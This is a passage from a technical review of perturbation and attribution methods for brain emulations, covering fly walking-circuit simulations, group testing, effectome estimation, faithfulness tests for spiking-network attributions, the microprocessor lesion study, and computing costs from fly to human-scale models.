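The best-studied example of systematic silencing is a search for the neurons that generate the fly's walking rhythm. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 nerve cord neurons that control the front legs. They modeled each neuron with a smooth firing rate instead of spikes, partly because some of the real neurons in this area don't spike. They repeated each experiment many times, each time giving the neurons new random but plausible properties.

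They first activated 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain, one at a time. Only 37 of them reliably produced a rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One was DNg100, which was already known to make headless flies walk. Another type, DNb08, had no known function, and when they activated it in headless flies, the legs moved rhythmically.

To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues drove DNg100 and silenced one neuron at a time, chosen at random with a preference for less active ones. They restored the neuron if the rhythm stopped and otherwise left it silent. They continued until they could not silence any other neuron without stopping the rhythm. Of 1,024 such searches, 636 ended with the same three neurons between DNg100 and the motor neurons. Two are excitatory (E1 and E2) and one is inhibitory (I1). DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1, which after a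 short delay inhibits both E1 and E2 until the cycle can start again. A simulation of this small circuit with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons produced a similar rhythm, but they ran the searches only on the non-spiking model.

They then returned to the full network and silenced each of the three neurons separately. The rhythm stopped when E1 or E2 was silenced but continued when I1 was, because other inhibitory neurons took over its role. In a simulation of a second fly's nerve cord, the searches usually ended with a different inhibitory neuron, I2.

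In a simplified version, the rhythm requires E1, E2 and at least one of I1 and I2. Silencing one neuron at a time gives E1 and E2 a score of 1 each and the inhibitory neurons 0, even though the rhythm needs one of them. The Shapley values are 5/12 for each excitatory neuron and 1/12 for each inhibitory one. I1, for example, restores the rhythm only when it returns after both excitatory neurons and before I2, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders.

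Mahdavi and colleagues used the same simulation to test the small circuit more strictly. They always kept DNg100 and the 144 motor neurons, which makes 148 neurons with E1, E2 and I1. They tested each version on 32 new sets of random neuron properties and measured the average loss in a rhythm score that runs from 0 to 1:

| Neurons kept besides DNg100 and the motor neurons | Average loss | Tests with a rhythm |
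|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Any two of E1, E2 and I1 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I1 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and a neuron of the same type as I2 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and a neuron of the same type as I2 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

In this reduced circuit all three neurons are necessary, including I1, which was not necessary in the full network. Both findings are correct because whether a neuron is necessary depends on which other neurons are present. A claim of necessity is therefore incomplete without the network it applies to.

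Mahdavi and colleagues call the 148-neuron circuit certified, meaning it passed a statistical test on data that the search had not used. The upper confidence limit had to be below 0.05 for the average loss and below 20% for the failure rate. The guarantee concerns the average, and in the worst of the 32 tests the loss was 0.332. The test also uses the simulation in which Pugliese and colleagues discovered the circuit, so it can't show that real flies walk this way.

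The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes some independent evidence. Another team traced connections from walking-related neurons in the brain and found a circuit of five neurons, one of which is in the three-neuron core. Neither team knows exactly why the two circuits differ so much. The simulated circuit doesn't coordinate the left and right legs, and an outside expert noted that the tracing considered only direct connections, so each method may have missed something. The most direct test would be to silence E1 or E2 in living flies, which Pugliese and colleagues predict would stop the leg rhythm that DNg100 drives.

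### Group testing

Silencing neurons one at a time is a slow way to find three important ones among thousands. Group testing is faster when most of the neurons don't matter. The investigator silences a large group at once. If the target survives, the whole group is unnecessary and one test has eliminated it. If not, the investigator splits the group and tests the parts separately.

In the ideal case, the number of tests grows in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of necessary neurons and $n$ is the number of candidates. The walking simulation has 4,459 candidates, and narrowing them to one takes about 12 halvings. If three neurons are necessary and both halves are tested each time, the search would take roughly 2 × 3 × 12 = 72 tests, compared with 4,459 for testing every neuron once.

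Mahdavi and colleagues ran a version of this search seven times with different random seeds. Five searches reached 148 neurons after 66 to 97 evaluations, each of which may involve several runs. Three of the five found exactly E1, E2 and I1, and the other two found the alternative with the I2-type neuron. The remaining two searches got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons, although they used less than half of the 400 evaluations allowed.

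The ideal number depends on two assumptions that neural circuits can violate. The first is that if silencing a group makes the target fail, the group must contain a necessary neuron. But silencing both members of a redundant pair also makes the target fail, even though neither neuron is necessary on its own. The second is that silencing more neurons never restores the target. But silencing an inhibitory neuron may restore a rhythm that an earlier removal had stopped.

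Redundant pairs also cause trouble when the members are in different groups, because each group looks unnecessary when tested alone but the target fails if the investigator silences both. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore retest the combined removal, and if it fails, they apply the removals one by one. The combined removal failed 73% of the time in small artificial circuits with a redundant pair, and never failed in circuits where both members of a pair were necessary.

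### How the answer depends on task and tolerance

Whether a neuron is necessary depends on what it must be necessary for and how much loss is acceptable. The circuit with the I2-type neuron in place of I1 lost 0.078 of the rhythm score. That is acceptable if the limit is 0.10 but not if it is 0.05, so the number of acceptable circuits depends on the limit.

The effect was much larger in a model of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, also made of non-spiking units. Mahdavi and colleagues kept the 18,752 sensory and motor neurons and searched for the smallest set of other neurons that preserved the motor response. The best set they found contained 94,826 of the 157,670 other neurons when they permitted a loss of 0.05, but only 93 when they permitted a loss of 0.5.

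The baseline for these numbers is a model with none of the other neurons. Its loss was 0.746 and it failed every test, so the 93 neurons made a real difference. In one of the group's smaller models, the stimulated neurons and motor neurons alone reproduced 95% of the response. Almost everything else in that model could be removed, but only because of which neurons the group had decided to keep from the start.

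To test the effect of the task, Mahdavi and colleagues returned to the walking simulation and changed only the target. For the original target, the average rhythm of the active motor neurons, the search kept 10 neurons besides DNg100 and the motor neurons. For a target based on how many motor neurons had a rhythm of their own, it kept four. The two sets shared three neurons, including E1 and E2. Some of this difference comes from the search, since the core of E1, E2 and I1 meets the original target with only three neurons. But a smaller circuit can also lose abilities that the target doesn't measure. Stronger input to DNg100 speeds up the rhythm in real flies and in the full network of Pugliese and colleagues, but not in the three-neuron circuit.

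### Measuring the direct effects between neurons

Perturbation experiments can also aim to list every direct effect between neurons, without targeting a particular behaviour. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes measuring how strongly each neuron in a living fly influences each of the others, and calls the result an effectome. The 121,327 neurons in the analysis could have about 15 billion effects on one another, but only about 0.01% of pairs have a synapse between them, which leaves roughly 1.5 million.

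The proposed experiment stimulates neurons with light that flickers at random. Let $L_t$ be the brightness at time step $t$, $X_t$ the activity of the stimulated neuron, and $Y_{t+1}$ the activity of another neuron one step later. The estimated effect of the first neuron on the second is:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{t+1}, L_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(X_t, L_t)}$$

If a unit of brightness raises $X$ by 0.5 and then $Y$ by 0.1, the estimated effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The light is needed because $X$ and $Y$ might be correlated only because some unrecorded neuron drives both. The light flickers at random, so its brightness is unrelated to that neuron's activity, and the neuron does not bias the estimate.

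The method uses the wiring as a prior, an initial guess that the data can correct. The guess is zero for unconnected pairs and proportional to the number of synapses for connected ones, with a sign that indicates excitation or inhibition. If the guess is wrong, for instance because two neurons communicate through diffusing chemicals, enough data will still lead to the right answer. In simulations, the prior reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. When the proposal appeared, nobody had tried the method on a real fly, and the necessary recording and stimulation techniques had not yet been combined.

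In a realistic neuron model, the estimate converges to the Jacobian, the matrix of local derivatives. The effectome therefore measures derivatives by perturbation. Like any derivative, it holds only for small changes, and it depends on what the brain is doing at the time.

An investigator with an emulation can read every direct connection from its stored weights, so the effectome is mainly useful for checking the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that tests of an emulation should include its responses to controlled perturbations, because many different models often fit recordings of undisturbed activity. A measured effectome would let investigators compare the emulation with the brain one connection at a time.

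The 10,000-fold reduction applies only to direct effects, because short chains of synapses link almost any two neurons in the fly brain. In a linear model, multiplying the matrix of direct effects by itself gives the effects that pass through two synapses, and further multiplication gives the effects of longer chains. This calculation fails in a network of spiking neurons because their thresholds make their responses nonlinear, so the investigator still has to silence a neuron and run the whole emulation to find its indirect effects.

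## How attributions from spiking networks are tested

Scores from surrogate gradients, proxy models or sampled Shapley values are estimates, unlike the measured effect of silencing a neuron, so they need to be checked for faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model does when the credited parts are changed. Even an attribution that matches a biologist's expectations needs this check, because it can still be wrong about the model.

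### Four tests and what they miss

Completeness error compares the sum of the scores with the change that they should explain. If $A_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $\Delta F$ is the change in the target quantity between the baseline and the actual input, then:

$$\text{completeness error} = \frac{\big|\sum_i A_i - \Delta F\big|}{|\Delta F|}$$

If a method's scores are supposed to add up to a given total, a large error in the sum means that some scores are wrong, but a small error is only weak evidence that they are right. For example, if ten neurons' scores correctly add up to 20 spikes, they will still add up to 20 after someone shuffles them among the neurons.

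A deletion test removes parts in order of their scores, highest first, and records the target after each removal. Suppose an image has four patches, and removing them in one order lowers a classifier's probability for its chosen class from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under this curve, with its width scaled to 1, is 0.25. Another order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, with an area of 0.58. The first order is better because its area is smaller. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so scores of 10, 6 and 4 would do as well as 18, 1 and 1.

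The results also depend on what replaces the removed part. If a black square covers part of a photograph, for example, a classifier may react to the square itself. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured a similar problem inside a non-spiking image classifier. They replaced the output of one internal block with its average, then compared the damage with that of an equally large disturbance in the same place, made by shuffling the block's channels. In the smallest version of the classifier, replacing the output with its average lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and shuffling lowered it by almost exactly as much. Most of the loss therefore came from disturbing the network at that point, not from losing what the block had computed. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, using the average lowered accuracy by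 up to 4.2 points more than shuffling did, so the comparison can detect blocks whose content matters. A similar control for silencing in an emulation would remove the same amount of synaptic input from randomly chosen neurons.

If a method uses random samples, an investigator can run it twice and correlate the two sets of scores. Poor agreement means the estimates are noisy, but two runs can agree and still share an error. For example, plain backpropagation from a spike count in the fly brain emulation returns the same zeros every time.

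The remaining test is to apply the method to a system whose mechanism is already known and see whether it finds that mechanism. This is the most direct check, but trained networks complicate it because they can learn to solve a task differently than their designers intended.

### The methods of 2021 to 2025

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, introduced spike activation maps, which need neither gradients nor a chosen class. A neuron that is active at time $t$ gets a score based on its earlier spikes, at times $t'$:

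$$N(t) = \sum_{t'} e^{-\gamma\,|t - t'|}$$

The constant $\gamma$ determines how fast old spikes lose their weight. With $\gamma = 0.5$, spikes one and two steps ago give a score of 0.97, and spikes eight and ten steps ago give 0.03. The idea is that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. Kim and Panda tested the maps on an 11-layer network that classified small photographs, mainly by comparing them with gradient-based heatmaps from a separate, non-spiking network. The comparison doesn't test faithfulness, since the two networks could rely on different parts of the picture.

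Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, later ran deletion tests on these maps. For greyscale photographs converted to spikes, removing the spikes that the maps scored highest did less damage than removing spikes at random, but reversing the sign of every score made the maps better than random. For hand gestures recorded with an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness, the original maps did better than the reversed ones. A high score on such a map can therefore mean opposite things in different networks.

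Bitar and his co-authors also adapted saliency maps and integrated gradients to spiking networks with surrogate gradients. On the gestures, deleting fewer than 5% of the possible spike locations, in the order given by integrated gradients, destroyed the classification. On the pixels of the photographs, integrated gradients did best among the methods that use the network's internals, but did not beat RISE and LIME, which only perturb the input. It was faster than both, taking about 1.5 seconds per map, compared with 13 for RISE and 50 for LIME. A simple saliency map took 0.026 seconds.

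In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) tested their method, temporal spike attribution, on a task with a known rule. Two sensors are each on or off, and the network must identify which of the four combinations is present. The method combines spike times with connection strengths and the state of the output layer. One version also gives a little negative credit to neurons that stay silent. This version was clearly more faithful, as it should be in a task where a silent sensor matters as much as an active one. It also did best on recordings from sensors in two people's homes, where the networks had to recognise activities such as sleeping or making breakfast.

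On the two-sensor task, the results for this version changed with the depth of the network:

| Network | Area in deletion test (lower is better) | Change in scores after a small change in input | Average size of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.115 | 0.334 | 0.411 |
| Middle | 0.426 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Deepest | 0.520 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The attributions for deeper networks look far more stable but are less faithful. They probably look stable because the method multiplies many numbers smaller than one, which shrinks the scores almost to zero.

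Nguyen and colleagues also report near-perfect "output-completeness", which measures whether the prediction stays the same after scrambling every part of the input with a score of exactly zero. This is different from the completeness of integrated gradients. A method that assigns nonzero scores even to the absence of spikes leaves little to scramble, so it could pass this test easily.

The most recent of these methods, from *SVEBI* (De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues, 2025), finds the filters (groups of units that detect one pattern anywhere in the image) whose average activity best predicts each class, and adds up their activity to make a heatmap. Switching off these filters lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of random ones, which is good evidence that the network uses them.

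The heatmaps are harder to judge because two tests of them disagreed. On pictures of 50 animal species, they scored 0.76 in the insertion test against 0.36 for integrated gradients with surrogates, but in the deletion test, where lower is better, integrated gradients did better, with 0.13 against 0.20. The insertion test started from a blurred picture and the deletion test replaced pixels with black, but this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tests also disagreed on handwritten digits, where both used black. De Laet and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients picks out scattered pixels. Deleting these spoils the whole picture, while inserting them into an empty one gives the network little to recognise.

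### Ten methods on one spiking transformer

Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot made the most informative comparison so far in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*, because they ran gradient and perturbation methods on the same transformers. These transformers cut each image into 64 patches, and each patch draws information from others through links that are either on or off, depending on whether a score crosses a threshold. The spiking version contains leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and runs for four time steps. The non-spiking version replaces the neurons with smooth units but keeps the threshold links.

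They trained each version from three random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and explained each network's predictions for 300 test images. The spiking networks classified 64% of test images correctly and the non-spiking ones 60%, both poor results for this dataset.

Integrated gradients with surrogates, applied to the pixels, missed a median of 24% of the output change in the spiking networks and 27% in the non-spiking ones. The threshold links between the pixels and the output are therefore enough to cause this failure, even without spiking neurons. A second version of the method changes the links directly, bypassing the thresholds that switch them. Its error rose from almost nothing to 6.5% when the network had spiking neurons, which is cleaner evidence that the neurons themselves break completeness.

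In the spiking networks, the version with a completeness error of 6.5% ranked the patches worse than the version with an error of 24%, judging by their average results in the deletion and insertion tests.

Sotero and colleagues ran six such tests, with removed patches turned black, blurred or grey. The table gives the area in the three deletion tests, where lower is better, and each method's mean and worst rank among ten methods over all six:

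| Method | Black | Blurred | Grey | Mean rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, pixels | 0.196 | 0.408 | 0.247 | 6.61 | 8.0 |
| Shapley sampling, black patches | 0.121 | 0.390 | 0.228 | 4.39 | 7.0 |
| Shapley sampling, blurred patches | 0.208 | 0.204 | 0.186 | 3.28 | 6.7 |
| Shapley sampling, grey patches | 0.206 | 0.343 | 0.106 | 3.39 | 6.7 |
| Thermal integration | 0.168 | 0.370 | 0.201 | 3.33 | 4.0 |
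| Random scores | 0.404 | 0.568 | 0.426 | not ranked | not ranked |

Shapley sampling ranked first in every test that removed patches the same way it did, but as low as sixth or seventh in others. The attribution scores also depended on what replaced the patches. Maps made with black patches and maps made with blurred ones had a rank correlation of only 0.31, although the scores in each map added up exactly to the output change for that replacement.

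This bias matters less if the investigator wants to know the effect of a specific intervention. Someone who wants to know what happens when neurons fall silent should compute Shapley values by silencing them, and should test those values by silencing them too. The bias is a serious problem when the replacement value is arbitrary, as when pixels in a photograph are replaced with black.

### Thermal integration

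Sotero and colleagues proposed thermal integration to avoid choosing a replacement for the input. It leaves the image alone and makes the network's own threshold units random. Let $h$ be a unit's distance above its threshold. The unit switches on with probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta h + c)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the unit is "hot" and its input has no effect, but the constant $c$ keeps it on as often as units of its kind normally are for that image. As $\beta$ grows, the unit cools until it is an ordinary threshold again. For example, if a unit is normally on 20% of the time and is now 0.5 above its threshold, its probability of being on is 0.20 at $\beta = 0$, 0.29 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 at $\beta = 10$.

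The procedure needs no derivatives and starts with every patch's units hot. It then cools the patches in stages, one at a time in random order, and credits each change in the output to the patch just cooled. It uses the same random numbers throughout a sample, so the credits add up exactly to the difference between the hot network's output and the normal network's output.

Each sample takes one forward pass with everything hot and then 13 stages of 64 passes, one per patch, for a total of 833. With 16 samples, explaining one image takes 13,328 passes, compared with 1,040 for Shapley sampling. A version that cools each patch in a single stage also takes 1,040, and its areas differed from the full method's by at most 0.017 on any test. It did significantly worse on both tests with blurred patches, but most users would probably accept that loss to save over 90% of the computation.

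Thermal integration never ranked below fourth, while every other method ranked sixth or worse on at least one test. Its mean rank was 3.33, practically the same as the 3.28 for Shapley sampling with blurred patches. These ranks depend on which tests and methods are compared. Thermal integration's consistency is more impressive than its mean rank suggests, because each version of Shapley sampling had two tests that used the same replacement as it did, while thermal integration had no such tests.

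The scores are noisy, however. Maps from two halves of the samples had an average correlation of 0.63. By the standard formula for combining two halves, two 16-sample maps would have a correlation of about 0.77. Reaching 0.95 would take about 90 samples per map, or 75,000 forward passes for one small photograph.

Two variants show that completeness is a poor measure of a ranking's quality. One starts from a network in which half of all links are on, regardless of how often each is normally on. Its scores add up exactly to the output change, but it did no better than random scores in the removal tests. The other heats one patch at a time and leaves the rest normal. The sum of its scores differs from the output change by a median of 140%, yet its areas were within 0.02 of the full method's on every test.

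Thermal integration also depends on the network having thresholds nearly everywhere. In the non-spiking networks, a patch could affect the output through smooth units that the method cannot heat, and thermal integration ranked eighth of ten. The fly models built from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons would suit it better in this respect, because their neurons influence one another only through spikes.

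### A processor with a known design

The most famous test on a known mechanism used a computer chip. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real version of this experiment, run on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The simulation contains 3,510 transistors and gives the voltage on every wire, and engineers understand the chip at every level.

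The "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, which is closer to activating a neuron than to silencing one. They then checked whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame of each game:

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
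| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors. Someone who didn't know the design might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because each transistor helps perform a simple function, such as adding two digits, that isn't specific to any game.

The lesion results were faithful, since forcing one of those transistors on does stop that game. But they did not reveal the adders, the registers that hold numbers, or the cycle of reading and carrying out instructions, which an engineer would use to explain the chip. Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function has no direct connection with brightness. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six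 patterns recovered the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but not what the chip did with them.

Part of the problem was the choice of target, because starting a game uses much of the chip at once and either succeeds or fails. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out.

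In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) criticized disabling one part at a time. They evolved a small network that played Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Silencing the network's neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single change. Using Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders, they ranked neuron 0 first in importance and traced its importance to the same connection.

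This is a good example of what lesioning neurons one at a time can miss, but a weaker answer to Jonas and Kording. Cutting connections one at a time had already identified the self-connection, and nobody knew the network's true mechanism in advance, so the Shapley ranking could not be checked against it. A better ranking of transistors also wouldn't show that a group of them forms an adder.

NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes a different remedy, in which an experimenter sets the inputs of a few transistors, observes the outputs, works out which logical operation they perform, and then moves on to larger circuits. This would probably work on a chip, but it requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins, and nobody knows whether the brain has such clear boundaries.

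Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, objects to using the chip as a test case. Trained networks resemble brains more closely, and their mechanisms are just as unknown. Lindsay considers the unknown mechanisms an advantage, because investigators who know the right answer may let it guide their analysis and then credit the method with finding it. Lindsay would test the method by using its explanation to predict the result of a new experiment, and then running that experiment.

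*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses the chip study to criticize AI interpretability, describing attention maps, probes and activation patching as "correlation maps" made without a theory of how the systems function. That label is wrong for activation patching, which changes the network's activity and measures the effect. The criticism about the missing theory still applies, because a list of causal effects doesn't explain what the parts compute together.

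### From classifiers and a chip to a brain

The classifier experiments are only indirect evidence about emulations. Most score pixels or patches of an image, while someone studying an emulation usually wants scores for neurons. Errors in surrogate gradients also tend to grow with the number of neurons on a path. Signals in the transformer cross a few layers in four time steps, but in a fly model they can circulate for thousands of steps.

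Bitar, Sotero and their colleagues also computed gradients through networks trained with surrogate gradients. This training may have kept many neurons close enough to their thresholds for the surrogate to be informative. Shiu and colleagues did not train their fly model this way, so surrogates could do worse there than these tests suggest.

Thermal integration would also need changes to work on a fly model. Sotero and colleagues set the lowest firing probability of a hot unit at one in 10,000 per time step. A fly model takes 10,000 steps per simulated second, so each normally silent neuron would fire about once a second when hot. The 126,945 neurons that stay silent in a simulation of the fly tasting sugar would together add more than 100,000 spikes per second.

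Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, have far more inputs, and are products of evolution. The chip is also much less tolerant of damage. Disabling any one of about 55% of its transistors stopped at least one game, whereas only 14 of the 200 most active neurons in the fly model were necessary for the response to sugar, and silencing a neuron often weakened that response without stopping it. Graded effects like these are more informative than whether a game starts. But the chip study shows that complete recordings and correct lesion results are not always enough to explain a system, and the same would be true of an emulation.

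An emulation does allow a test on a partly known mechanism. Pugliese and colleagues found that the simulated walking rhythm stops without either of two excitatory neurons, E1 and E2, so a good attribution of the rhythm should rank both highly. Because these neurons were identified by silencing, the test would favour methods based on silencing. To avoid this bias, the investigator could follow Lindsay's procedure, using the attribution to predict the effect of silencing an untried combination of neurons and then running the emulation to check the prediction.

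## Computing cost from a fly brain to a human brain

A method can pass every test of faithfulness and still take too long to use on a whole brain. Checking the computing-time half of premise 3 is mostly arithmetic with two numbers, how many forward runs a method needs and how long each run takes to compute. In this section, a forward run simulates one second of brain time.

### Counting forward runs

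Let $N$ be the number of neurons, which is 139,248 in the version of the fly model that Asis used and about 86 billion in a human brain. The costs in forward runs are:

| Method | Formula | Fly | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One backward pass | $b$ | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | $m\,b$ | 200 | 200 |
| Silencing every neuron | $R\,N$ | 139,248 | 86 billion |
| Silencing every pair | $R\,N(N-1)/2$ | 9.7 billion | 3.7 × 10²¹ |
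| Shapley sampling | $M\,N$ | 13.9 million | 8.6 trillion |
| Group search, at best | $2k\log_2 N$ | 3,400 | 7,300 |
| Proxy model | $T$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they depend on the values chosen for the other letters. The table assumes that a forward run and its backward pass together take as much computation as $b = 4$ forward runs, although derivatives in Jaxley took 3 to 20 times as long as the simulation alone. Integrated gradients repeats the two passes at $m = 50$ points along its path. $R$ is the number of repeats needed because of noise, and the table uses the best case, $R = 1$. Shapley sampling uses $M = 100$ random orders, and the group search looks for $k = 100$ necessary neurons. The proxy trains on $T = 10{,}000$ perturbed runs, after which each query takes little computation.

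The last two rows are the least certain. A group search needed only 66 to 97 evaluations to find the walking circuit, but redundant neurons can make it fail. $T$ is a guess, and it would probably need to be larger for a human brain than for a fly brain.

Each run also takes more computation in a larger brain. If the number of connections per neuron stays the same, doubling the number of neurons doubles the computation needed for a backward pass, quadruples the computation needed to silence every neuron one at a time, and multiplies the computation needed to silence every pair by eight.

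For surrogate gradients, $b$ could be far larger than 4. A simulator saves work in the forward run by skipping the connections of neurons that didn't spike. But surrogate gradients also pass credit through silent neurons, so the backward pass can't skip those connections. If neurons fire 7 times per second on average and a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds (ms), only about one neuron in 1,400 spikes in each step. A backward pass that visits every connection at every step would therefore do about 1,400 times as much work on connections as the forward run. A narrower surrogate curve would reduce this work by letting the backward pass skip neurons far from their thresholds. EventProp, which explains only spike times, avoids the problem because it processes connections only when a neuron spikes.

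### The fly brain in hours and years

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* compares the speed of the fly model on 12 Loihi 2 chips with its speed in Brian 2, a standard simulator that runs on ordinary processors. Only the first column of times is measured. The other two multiply it by the number of runs:

| Simulation | One run | Every neuron once | Every pair once |
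|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2, fly tasting sugar | 4.4 s | 7.1 days | 1,360 years |
| Loihi 2, fly tasting sugar | 0.054 s | 2.1 hours | 17 years |
| Brian 2, all neurons firing at 40 Hz | 14 s | 23 days | 4,300 years |
| Loihi 2, all neurons firing at 40 Hz | 5.8 s | 9.3 days | 1,780 years |

Silencing every neuron in the fly model is therefore practical, even on ordinary hardware. With 100 random orders, Shapley sampling would take about nine days on the Loihi chips for the sugar test and about two years in Brian 2.

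The Loihi chips' speed advantage depends on how active the brain is. They were 82 times faster than Brian 2 when about 0.3% of the neurons were active, but only 2.4 times faster when every neuron fired at 40 Hz. These timings exclude recording spikes, which slows the chips considerably, and attribution requires recording at least the target neuron. The chips also can't represent the strongest connections, so the developers capped 1,091 of them. This raised some neurons' firing rates, so silencing scores from the chips would describe a slightly different model.

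Silencing runs are independent of one another, so an investigator can divide them among many cheap machines. The single low-cost chip in *FPGAFly* takes an average of 0.87 seconds to simulate one second. Silencing each of the model's 166,700 neurons once, for one simulated second each, would take 1.7 days on one chip or about four hours on ten.

Using more hardware for a single run can make it slower. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that a standard model of a small patch of cortex ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight. Someone with eight processors would get more simulation done by running two copies of the model, each on four processors.

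Testing every pair of neurons in the fly is still impractical, but the list can be narrowed to pairs of neurons that fire. When the model of Shiu and colleagues simulated the taste of sugar, only 455 neurons fired. They form about 103,000 pairs, which the Loihi chips could test in an hour and a half. This shortcut can miss some interactions, because silencing an active inhibitory neuron might allow a previously silent neuron to fire, and silencing that neuron as well would then have an effect.

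### Memory and checkpointing

A backward pass also has to store every neuron's state at every time step. If the voltage and the synaptic current take 4 bytes each, the totals for one simulated second, or 10,000 steps, are:

$$\text{fly: } 2 \times 4 \times 139{,}248 \times 10{,}000 \approx 11 \text{ gigabytes}$$

$$\text{human: } 2 \times 4 \times 86 \times 10^9 \times 10{,}000 \approx 6.9 \text{ petabytes}$$

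Many graphics processors (GPUs) could hold the fly's data, but a petabyte is a million gigabytes. Checkpointing reduces the memory by recomputing most of the states when they are needed:

1. During the forward run, save the state of the whole network only once every 100 steps, which gives 100 checkpoints.
2. Load the last checkpoint, rerun the 100 steps after it, and keep all 100 states.
3. Work backwards through those states, then delete them.
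4. Repeat with the previous checkpoint until the pass reaches the start.

The computer never holds more than about 200 states instead of 10,000, and the extra computation amounts to one more forward run. If a run has $L$ steps and the program saves every $c$ steps, the number of states in memory is:

$$\frac{L}{c} + c$$

Memory use is smallest when $c = \sqrt{L}$, which is 100 for a one-second run. By this arithmetic, the fly brain needs about 220 megabytes and the human brain about 140 terabytes. Because this minimum grows with the square root of the run's length, ten seconds of human brain activity would take about 440 terabytes.

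These figures leave out some smaller items, such as spikes still travelling between neurons. They also assume that the rerun reproduces the original spikes exactly, which parallel hardware doesn't guarantee. In *FPGAFly*, rounding makes the result depend on the order in which spikes arrive, so the design always delivers them in the same order. Shrinking the checkpoints by rounding the numbers in them isn't safe either. When *FPGAFly* stored each neuron's state in 24 bits instead of 41, firing rates hardly changed, but only 42% of spikes matched exactly.

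Other methods need less memory. EventProp stores only spikes. A human brain firing at 7 Hz would produce about 600 billion spikes per second, so each second of activity would take about 10 terabytes at 16 bytes per spike. BrainTrace's memory grows with the number of neurons but not with the length of the run. However, if either method produced a 4-byte attribution score for each of 100 trillion connections, the scores alone would take 400 terabytes.

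### From cortex models to a human-sized network

Researchers have measured simulation speeds for several models between the fly and human brains in size. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex on 32 GPUs. Building the network took 56 seconds, and simulating one second of activity took about 15. For experiments that silence neurons, it is therefore better to build the network once, save its state, and start every run from there.

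A much more detailed model of the mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, took up to 32 seconds per simulated second on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to GeekWire. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes the largest model with a published speed, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The model ran on 14,012 GPUs and took 65 seconds per simulated second with neurons firing at 7 Hz on average.

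The last column of this table is again arithmetic:

| Model | Neurons | One run (measured) | Every neuron once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, four processors | 77,000 | 0.044 s | 57 minutes |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 GPUs | 4.13 million | 15 s | 2 years |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 32 s | 9 years |
| Human-sized network, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 65 s | 177,000 years |

Silencing one neuron in the human-sized network would be affordable. One run uses about 253 GPU-hours, which costs roughly $500 at $2 per GPU-hour. If noise makes 40 matched pairs of runs necessary, testing one neuron would take the whole machine about an hour and a half and cost about $40,000. Silencing every neuron would be impractical. Even simulating only the 200 ms after each silencing would take about 35,000 years, and repeats for noise would add to that.

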